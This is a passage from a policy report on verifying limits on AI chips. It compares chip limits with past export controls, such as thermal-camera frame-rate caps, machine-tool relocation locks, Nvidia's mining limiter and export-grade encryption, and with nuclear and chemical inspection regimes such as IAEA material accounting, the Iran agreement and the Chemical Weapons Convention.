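If a slow camera and a fast one share the same parts, software may be enough to turn the slow one into the fast one. BIS responded in *Revisions to License Requirements and License Exception Eligibility for Certain Thermal Imaging* (Federal Register, 2009) by requiring a licence to export software that could raise such cameras' frame rates above 9 hertz. BIS wrote that the rule would cover software for cameras already abroad. The rule did not require makers to redesign the cameras.

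In 2013 hobbyists discovered that the FLIR E4, an inexpensive thermal camera, contained the same sensor as the far more expensive E8. By changing a configuration file, they raised its resolution from 80 × 60 to 320 × 240 pixels. Unlike the 9-hertz limit, this was a commercial restriction, which FLIR had set to protect the price of the E8. The case still shows that a software setting gives little protection when owners have a strong reason to unlock the hidden feature.

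BIS also eased some controls in 2009 because other countries were making more of these cameras. For 36 countries, it removed the licence requirement on most sales of cameras with frame rates up to 60 hertz and no more than 111,000 picture elements, just above the 110,592 in a common 384 × 288 sensor. In return, exporters had to send BIS a report twice a year with each buyer's name and address and the serial number of every camera that had one. This was closer to a product registry than anything American chipmakers now file. The current requirement, described in BIS's *Thermal imaging camera reporting*, is much narrower, covering exports of more than 100 thermal monoculars or binoculars to certain close allies where no individual licence applies.

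Even for a slow, 9-hertz camera, BIS can tell an exporter that a licence is needed because of the risk that the camera will reach a military user. In 2024 BIS relaxed the related rules for close allies. The scrutiny a sale gets therefore depends on the camera's frame rate, but the buyer's identity can override this.

This arrangement resembles the 2023 export rules for AI chips, which also led a maker to sell a slower version of the same hardware abroad. But buyers can combine slow chips to match faster ones, and a thousand H20s add up to about 150 H100s. Combining even a thousand 9-hertz cameras would not produce one good gunsight. Chinese companies also sell fast thermal cameras, so the camera limit now mainly affects sales of American ones.

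### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal into precise shapes. The most advanced can move the cutter or the workpiece along five axes, which suits them to making aircraft parts, missile components and centrifuges for enriching uranium. A maker can check its first customer, but not whoever buys the machine from that customer years later. Some Japanese makers therefore added a sensor that detects when someone relocates the machine. The machine then will not start until the owner gets a new code from the maker.

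Marubeni Citizen fitted the sensors in 2001 to machines bound for Asia and made them standard on new machines in April 2007, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs*. Mazak, a larger Japanese maker, later began putting them in all its new machines. American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* describes resale as the gap the sensors were meant to close. Brian Papke, president of Mazak's American company, accepted that some customers might be reluctant to buy a machine with a lock, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*.

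Russia has nevertheless obtained many advanced machine tools since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *War Machine* (2024), by C4ADS, a research group that traces illicit trade, found that brokers in third countries were supplying foreign machines to Russian arms contractors and to Russian subsidiaries of foreign makers that had supposedly left the country. In *Putting the Pieces Together*, C4ADS used Russian trade records from 2023 to trace five-axis machines that had probably come through an intermediary, in breach of European Union sanctions.

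This is evidence of diversion, but it doesn't prove that the locks failed. Customs records show a machine's model, but not whether it had a sensor or whether anyone bypassed it. A broker might also send a new machine straight to Russia before anyone installs it, or get a genuine code by giving the maker a false address. Ukraine evidently thought that existing safeguards were too weak. Its government published a database of machine tools from 140 companies that were used in Russian arms production. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Database tools of war in the weapon of the aggressor* lists the accompanying advice to makers, which included GPS trackers, inspections and remote shutdown systems.

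Buyers can also get around relocation locks on Japanese machines by buying from makers outside Japan and Europe. Chinese shipments of computer-controlled machine tools to Russia rose about tenfold after the invasion, reaching $68 million in July 2023. *New Information on Shenyang Machine Tool Company’s Illicit Sales to North Korea* (Albright and Faragasso, 2025) reports that a Chinese maker sold North Korea advanced machines containing Western software, although the law of the software's home country banned its re-export.

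The closest parallel for AI chips to the motion sensors in machine tools is location verification, since both address the problem of an apparently honest buyer passing the product on. Machine tools are in some ways easier to control. Each weighs several tonnes, and its owner depends on the maker for spare parts and repairs and so has reason to stay on good terms with it. A smuggler can carry AI chips in a suitcase and replace any that break. But a timed reply from a chip can confirm that it is still near its declared site, whereas a motion sensor detects only that a machine has moved.

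### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards faster than Nvidia could make them. Miners make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle and are paid for correct ones, and graphics cards were good at this. Nvidia wanted to keep some cards for gamers, so it designed the RTX 3060, released that February, to detect Ethereum mining and halve its speed without slowing games.

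Nvidia told journalists that the limiter needed a secure exchange between the driver (the program through which a computer controls the card), the chip and the card's firmware, according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. Less than a month after the launch, Nvidia released a test version of the driver that lacked the complete limiter. As AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* explains, the scheme depended on nobody defeating the throttle, and Nvidia's own release had defeated it. With that driver, a card could make more than 50 million guesses per second.

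Nvidia withdrew the driver and told TechRadar, for *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, that it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Withdrawal made little difference, because miners already had copies. Cards already sold could go on using the faulty driver, so Nvidia could protect only new ones. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) reports that cards shipped from mid-May required a newer driver.

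The revised limiter lasted longer. By August 2021 the developers of a mining program called NBMiner had found settings that recovered about 70% of full speed without triggering it. In May 2022 the company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. That September Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

In the 16 months between the release of the revised cards and the end of mining, a miner with the best available software ran at half speed for about three months, at 70% for about nine and at full speed for about four, an average of roughly three-quarters of full speed. The limiter slowed miners much less than Nvidia had intended, and cards stayed scarce through 2021 anyway.

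Miners had strong reasons to defeat the limit. At the prices of early 2021, an RTX 3060 at full speed earned perhaps $3 to $4 a day before electricity. Doubling the speed of 1,000 limited cards would have added more than $500,000 a year in revenue. One group of programmers could write a workaround, and everyone else could download it.

This case is the closest precedent for an adjustable cap on AI chips because it involved the same company, similar hardware and a limit meant to slow one use without slowing others. It is also a rare test of a workload classifier against people with a reason to deceive it, who recovered much of the lost speed within months. Petrie's offline licence would avoid that weakness because it only counts clock cycles, but it would still be vulnerable to a mistake like Nvidia's. If the company released one signed version of the firmware without the licence check, every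 owner of a compatible chip could install it and refuse later updates.

### Features that makers unlock for a fee

Companies also lock features for profit, and some of those locks are harder to bypass. Intel introduced Intel On Demand for certain server processors in 2022. The processors already contain circuits for tasks such as compressing data, and customers pay to activate those circuits. Each processor accepts only a licence that Intel has signed for that particular processor.

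This has some of the mechanisms that a chip regulator would need, but the customer's incentives are very different. Anyone can buy the feature, so a customer who breaks the lock saves at most the price of the licence. If a licence costs $2,000, it makes no financial sense to spend $50,000 on laboratory work to unlock one processor. Intel's customers are also mostly large businesses, which value their warranties and want to avoid lawsuits.

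An AI developer that has been refused a licence by a regulator cannot buy one at any price, so it would gain the full value of the chip's extra speed by breaking the lock. Intel's experience is therefore good evidence that licensing can work technically and administratively, but poor evidence that it can hold against someone the regulator wants to stop.

Owners with the right skills can sometimes break even the locks on paid features. In 2023 researchers, most of them at the Technical University of Berlin, interfered with the power supply of the AMD processor in a Tesla's computer and got it to run their own code. They could then turn on features that Tesla charges for, such as heated rear seats. Designers of AI chip licences worry about the same type of physical attack.

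### Encryption weak enough to break

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Exported software could use secret keys of at most 40 bits and RSA keys of at most 512 bits. Browsers and websites used RSA to agree on a secret key. Bassill recounts that the international versions of the leading web browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, had these limits. American customers could get versions with 128-bit secret keys.

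A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. That was too many for a casual eavesdropper to try, but an intelligence agency could try them all, and soon students could too. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found a 40-bit key from a Netscape session in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found another in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken them about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long.

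The US limit on encryption in exported browsers was in the software, and owners could remove it. Fortify, a free program from Australia, upgraded the exported Netscape browser to full strength. From 1997 the government also allowed exported browsers to switch to 128-bit keys if a website, usually a bank's, presented a special certificate. This was an early form of licensed unlocking, and it required every exported browser to contain the strong encryption already. Foreign companies could also write their own encryption software, and the United States largely gave up the limits in 1999 and 2000.

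The White House announced the Clipper chip in 1993 as a way to allow strong encryption while preserving government access to encrypted communications. The National Security Agency designed it. The chip, intended first for telephones, encrypted calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of a separate key built into each chip, and police with legal authority could get both halves and listen. To make this possible, the chip sent a block of identifying data with every call, and the receiving chip would not work without a valid block.

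In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip tested the block with a checksum of only 16 bits. That allows 65,536 possibilities, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, without breaking into the chip's sealed casing. This took about 42 minutes on average with Blaze's equipment and would give the user strong encryption that the police could not open.

Clipper probably failed because few people outside the government wanted it, not because of the flaw. Using it was voluntary, and customers could buy encryption without a government key. Nvidia had reason to cite Clipper against kill switches, since foreign buyers of AI chips may react the same way. But Clipper competed with free software that worked just as well, whereas customers who reject Nvidia's chips have to find other hardware, which for now is slower and scarcer.

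The export modes outlived the law that created them because programmers left them in browsers and web servers so that old software could still connect. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that used these modes. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website would change the browser's request into one for export-grade encryption. CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) describes how the website would answer with a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted although they had not requested one. By then, according to Feisty Duck, anyone could break such a key within hours for as little as $100. Some servers also kept the same temporary key for a long time, so breaking it once exposed many visitors.

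Heninger and Halderman report in *The legacy of export grade cryptography in the 21st century* that 36.7% of 14 million websites with browser-trusted certificates still supported export modes. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) calls those modes weak by design. The National Security Agency's website was among those affected. Two months after FREAK, another team disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on a different way of agreeing on keys. Both attacks exposed Americans, although the export limits had never applied to them.

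A built-in throttle could leave a similar weakness in AI chips. If a government repealed its cap but the circuits stayed in millions of chips, an attacker who learned how to trigger them could slow a hospital's or a rival's computers years later. The comparison with encryption is otherwise looser, since nobody can copy an H100. The limit on encryption collapsed so completely because anyone can copy strong encryption at no cost.

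### Which limits lasted

| Limit | Where it was | Who could lift it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and altitude cut-off in receivers | Usually firmware | The maker | Still common; slow drones are unaffected |
| Deliberate GPS error | Satellites | The US government | Users corrected it; ended in 2000 |
| 9 hertz in thermal cameras | The slow version of a camera, sometimes in software | The maker, or an owner with suitable software | Still in force; faster foreign cameras are available |
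| Relocation lock on machine tools | Motion sensor and controller | The maker | Still in use; Russia gets machines through brokers and from China |
| Half-speed mining on the RTX 3060 | Driver, firmware and chip | Nvidia, and later authors of mining software | Failed by mistake in 2021; fully defeated in 2022 |
| 40-bit keys | Exported software | Owners with free software | Students broke the keys within hours; largely dropped by 2000 |
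| Clipper's police access | Sealed chip | Nobody officially; users could get around it | Few buyers |

Whether these limits survived depended more on buyers' motives than on engineering. The surviving limits block things most customers never wanted, such as navigation at missile speed, whereas miners and users of encryption wanted what the limits withheld. Buyers of capped AI chips, like miners, want the withheld performance, and they have far more money at stake. If firmware alone held a $12,000 chip to one-sixth of its speed, unlocking it would be worth as much as buying five more capped chips, or $60,000. For an owner of 10,000 chips, that is $600 million.

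Putting a limit in hardware helped less than one might expect. The GPS error was in orbit and Clipper was in a sealed chip, yet users got around both without touching the hardware. Where the limit was placed had more effect on how easily an attack could be repeated. Anyone could copy the mining software or Fortify, so one success let everyone avoid the limit, whereas a code for one Mazak machine does not start another. Petrie's licences follow the better Mazak model because each is tied to an individual chip, provided that no version of the firmware lets an owner skip them.

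Buyers got around some limits without breaking them, by turning to uncapped alternatives such as Chinese machine tools, foreign encryption software and corrected GPS signals. The H20's factory-set speed is hard to tamper with, but a Chinese company may be able to buy Huawei's chips instead. A treaty that covered Huawei would remove that option, but it would also increase the reward for cheating, because secretly unlocking a chip would then give its owner an advantage that nobody could legally buy.

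## Declared stocks and agreed ceilings in nuclear and chemical control

A government that secretly makes a nuclear or chemical weapon gains something its rivals cannot legally have. The treaties against these weapons rely largely on bookkeeping to catch such violations. Governments declare what they hold, inspectors check the declarations, and in a few cases an agreed ceiling limits the total. Several proposed AI treaties copy this arrangement, so it matters how well the arrangement has worked and how closely chips resemble uranium.

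### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to make them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Each country reports how much of this material it has and where. Inspectors count containers, weigh some of them and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material.

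The inspectors then look for a gap between the books and the real stock, which the European Nuclear Society's *Material unaccounted for* defines in those terms:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 60 and ships 55. Its books show 105 kilograms, but inspectors measure 104.2, so 0.8 kilograms is unaccounted for. The difference doesn't necessarily mean theft, since plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error.

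Inspectors judge the gap against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a government might make one bomb, allowing for production losses. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that uranium bombs need, in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing first, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, according to a passage quoted by Moore (2025) in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The gap in the example is a tenth of a significant quantity.

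Large plants are harder to check. If inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the standard error of their measurements can be at most 8 ÷ 3.3, or about 2.4 kilograms. (The 3.3 allows 1.65 standard errors for each of the two risks.) A plant that handled 240 kilograms between stocktakings with a 1% error would just meet that standard. But a big reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, can handle 8,000 kilograms a year. A 1% error on that amount is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also need cameras, frequent checks and instruments inside the plant.

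Some critics think the official quantities are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current levels. If the quantity for plutonium were 1 kilogram, even the small plant above would fail the test.

### Plants that nobody declared

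Nuclear accounts cover only the material a government admits to having. Baker found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity from a site under full IAEA inspection, but Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that inspectors failed to notice. Iraq, which came closest to a bomb, did some of its secret work in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, and outsiders learned of it only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

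The diplomats who designed the inspections around 1970 left this gap partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and thought wider access was politically impossible. After Iraq, governments agreed on the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors still depend heavily on tips from intelligence agencies about where to look.

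Declarations help even when they are false, because a liar has to supply details. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large amounts of barite, a heavy mineral, and later told the IAEA that it was for shielding hospital radiation rooms. But the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor. A chip registry would force a smuggler to invent buyers, addresses and dates that someone could check.

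### Ceilings on Iran's enrichment

The 2015 agreement with Iran combined this kind of accounting with caps. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, can raise the share to 3–5% for power stations or about 90% for weapons. Iran agreed with six major powers to limit three things in exchange for relief from sanctions.

| What the agreement limited | Before | Ceiling | For how long |
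|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to 20%, until January 2014 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg of uranium gas, containing 202.8 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |

Each ceiling made the others more effective, much as a limit on the number of chips strengthens a limit on their speed. Iran's whole permitted stock contained about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, a tenth of a significant quantity. American officials estimated that, with the ceilings in place, Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

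Instruments on the pipes measured enrichment continuously, and inspectors also monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Baker found only one new kind of monitoring in the agreement, a channel through which Iran had to get approval for nuclear-related purchases abroad. The rest consisted mostly of standard methods, applied more often or at more kinds of sites.

The agreement did not settle what Iran had done earlier. According to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the IAEA paused its investigation of undeclared material and sites from 2015 to 2018 and began a new one in 2019. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy* says the resulting report connected activities at some of the sites to work from before 2003.

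### What inspectors saw after the limits broke down

President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018. From July 2019 Iran openly exceeded the ceilings one after another, and in April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%. Inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants, so they could measure the breaches. In January 2023 an unannounced inspection at the Fordow plant found that Iran had connected some centrifuges in a way it had not declared. Samples from the same plant contained particles enriched to 83.7%, which Iran called an unintended fluctuation.

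Shortly before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, the IAEA confirmed that all of the country's enrichment work was still under inspection, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's enriched uranium stock on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kilograms, almost 50 times the old ceiling. Of this, 440.9 kilograms, more than ten significant quantities, was enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had directly verified all but 8 kilograms of that 440.9.

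Accurate accounting of Iran's uranium therefore outlasted the caps by almost six years. But in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended access to its centrifuge workshops, so the IAEA no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had.

The bombing ended most of the monitoring that remained in Iran. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and IAEA inspectors were due there on the 13th, the day the attacks began. They have never seen the plant, and the agency does not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which describes the agency's latest confidential report. A September 2025 agreement to resume inspections lasted ten weeks. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored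 some of its most highly enriched uranium, but it could not inspect them.

New American and Israeli attacks at the end of that month stopped all inspections until June, when inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr power station. In a statement that month, the IAEA (2026) acknowledged having "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites. Pandey (2026) reported in *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected access under an interim deal between Washington and Tehran. By 19 November, inspectors still did not have that access. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Bushehr was the only site they had inspected in the previous quarter and that the highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for.

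The years from 2019 to 2025 are encouraging for AI chips because they show that a register can stay accurate after a cap has failed. But in February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran’s essential security considerations", a warning that inspectors' access is not assured. A government asked to list its data centres may now fear that the list will help an attacker.

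### One tonne of nerve agent

Chemical control poses a different problem because chemical companies handle many ingredients of weapons every day. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons outright and sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, by their danger and their ordinary uses. The thresholds below apply to a site's annual quantity.

| Chemicals | Declare above | Routine inspections above | National ceiling |
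|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX | 100 grams | Any declared site | One tonne |
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | None |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene, used in plastics and as a First World War gas | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | None |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | None |

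The one-tonne ceiling covers everything a country holds at any time for research, medicine or protection, such as testing gas masks. It is far too low for a large arsenal. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the last of them, the United States, finished destroying its share in July 2023. But the ceiling does not prevent terrorism, since the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 used only a few litres of sarin.

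Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) normally visit about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites subject to inspection each year. At that rate, they visit an average site about once every twenty years, though they visit the more dangerous ones more often. Companies get 48 hours' notice at Schedule 2 sites and five days' notice at Schedule 3 sites. The inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

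Chemical companies worried that inspectors would steal their recipes, so negotiators included them in trial inspections and wrote protections into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under "managed access", a company may cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers, as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' question. The inspectors' chemical analyser can run in a mode that reports only substances relevant to the treaty and hides everything else in the sample. Inspectors of AI computing would want a similar device that could confirm that a job was within the limits without revealing the model. They do not yet have one, whereas chemists already had an instrument that could identify sarin reliably.

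The treaty also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, but no member did so in its first 25 years. Governments may have feared making a false accusation or provoking a retaliatory demand. An inspection power that goes unused probably deters few countries from cheating.

### What the regimes cost and missed

| Regime | Time to build | Running cost | What it missed |
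|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA nuclear inspections | Research reactors around 1960; all declared material from the early 1970s; wider powers from 1997 | About $150 million in 2022 | Secret programmes in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria |
| Iran agreement | 20 months of talks after an interim deal, then six months to take effect | About €9 million a year for the IAEA | Older undeclared work, which the IAEA pursued from 2019 |
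| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 years of formal talks from 1980, then more than four to take effect | Roughly €80 million a year | Some Libyan mustard gas, part of Syria's arsenal, and the nerve agent used in Salisbury |

Libya's new government reported a hidden stock of mustard gas after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, just over five months after Russia announced that it had destroyed its last declared chemical weapons. In each case, inspectors had supervised the destruction of a declared stock while another stayed hidden.

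Inspections are cheap. The $150 million the IAEA spends on them would buy about 5,000 H100s. Governments and companies bear larger costs. The United States, for example, spent about $40 billion destroying its chemical weapons.

### Baker's case for the comparison

Baker, who did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, thinks inspectors could verify limits on large training runs by methods much like these. Baker lists the objections governments raised to nuclear inspections, mostly secrecy, cost and lack of precedent. For each one, Baker looks for a nuclear case in which the problem was at least as bad and governments still accepted inspections.

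The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, which is more sensitive information than the address of a data centre. Inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design. Each side also stationed 30 people outside missile factories in the other's country to check what left the gates, a method that might suit chip factories. Baker's rough estimates suggest that inspecting data centres would cost less than, or about as much as, governments accepted for nuclear sites. Nuclear verification developed gradually, starting with research reactors, so Baker recommends starting with a limited system for chips that governments can expand later.

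The argument is persuasive about politics, but it depends on engineers developing secure, private and affordable ways to check the hardware. Ansari found three years later that the mechanisms treaties need most were still the least mature. Baker reports no known major failure of the strongest nuclear inspection systems, but this is limited evidence because few governments have tried to cheat them and the Additional Protocol is almost untested against secret plants.

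Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, rejected the nuclear model for AI in 2023, partly because nuclear material leaves physical traces and software does not. This is a strong objection to inspecting finished models, which anyone can copy, but a weaker one to Baker's proposal to inspect chips.

### Chips compared with uranium and phosgene

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which can stick to pipes, so the number of chips in the racks should match the register exactly. But small errors still matter at a large site. If 1% of 100,000 H100s were missing, those 1,000 chips could reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in less than ten months at 40% of top speed.

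The number of holders is manageable for large clusters but much less so for small ones. The IAEA carried out inspections in 190 countries in 2024, and Baker notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the nuclear one. But inspectors have full access only in countries that gave up nuclear weapons. The agency's conclusions for China, the United States and the three other recognised nuclear powers covered only "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI treaty would have to start with China and the United States, which makes the American–Soviet missile treaties a closer precedent. Those treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year. Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, and it expired in February 2026.

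Civilian demand is the biggest obstacle to a cap. Hardly any company needs weapons-grade uranium or sarin, so strict limits on them barely affect industry. Phosgene killed many thousands of soldiers in the First World War, but the chemical treaty sets no ceiling on it because manufacturers use millions of tonnes a year. They only have to declare it and admit inspectors. AI chips are also in heavy civilian demand, so the chemical precedent gives much stronger support to a registry than to a cap. The Iran agreement did cap a useful civilian technology, but it applied to one country under heavy sanctions, and Iran observed the limits for only three and a half years.

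A limit on chips would also need changing far more often than one on nuclear material. The significant quantity for plutonium has stayed at 8 kilograms for decades because the physics has not changed. The equivalent for chips might be the number needed to train a model with 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is about 800 H100s running at 40% of top speed. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, about 130 could train an equally capable model after one year and 22 after two. Centrifuges have never improved that quickly, but they do improve, which is why the Iran agreement restricted their type as well as their number.

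Nuclear inspectors can wipe a cloth over a surface and find particles of enriched uranium long after enrichment has stopped. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Heat and electricity use can reveal a large site, but only while the chips are running. Ansari found no published figures for how often power readings would wrongly suggest training. The power draw can also be small, as with BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, which used an average of about 150 kilowatts during training.

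The hardest problem is that an owner can misuse a declared chip without moving it. Centrifuges can also be misused in place, as happened at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, but inspectors there could see the altered pipes and test uranium particles. A data centre can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one in seconds, and an inspector would still find every chip in its rack.

Scher and Thiergart suggest accounting for chips' working time as well as the chips themselves. For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm the jobs behind 7 million of them, 200,000 are unaccounted for. At 40% of top speed, those hours are enough for about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, less than a third of the draft treaty's limit on training. But if the same gap recurred every month, the total would exceed the limit by the fourth month.

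To check the log, inspectors could re-run some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both governments trust. Scher and Thiergart call building one "a tall order". Without such a data centre, inspectors would depend much more on records from hardware the owner controls.
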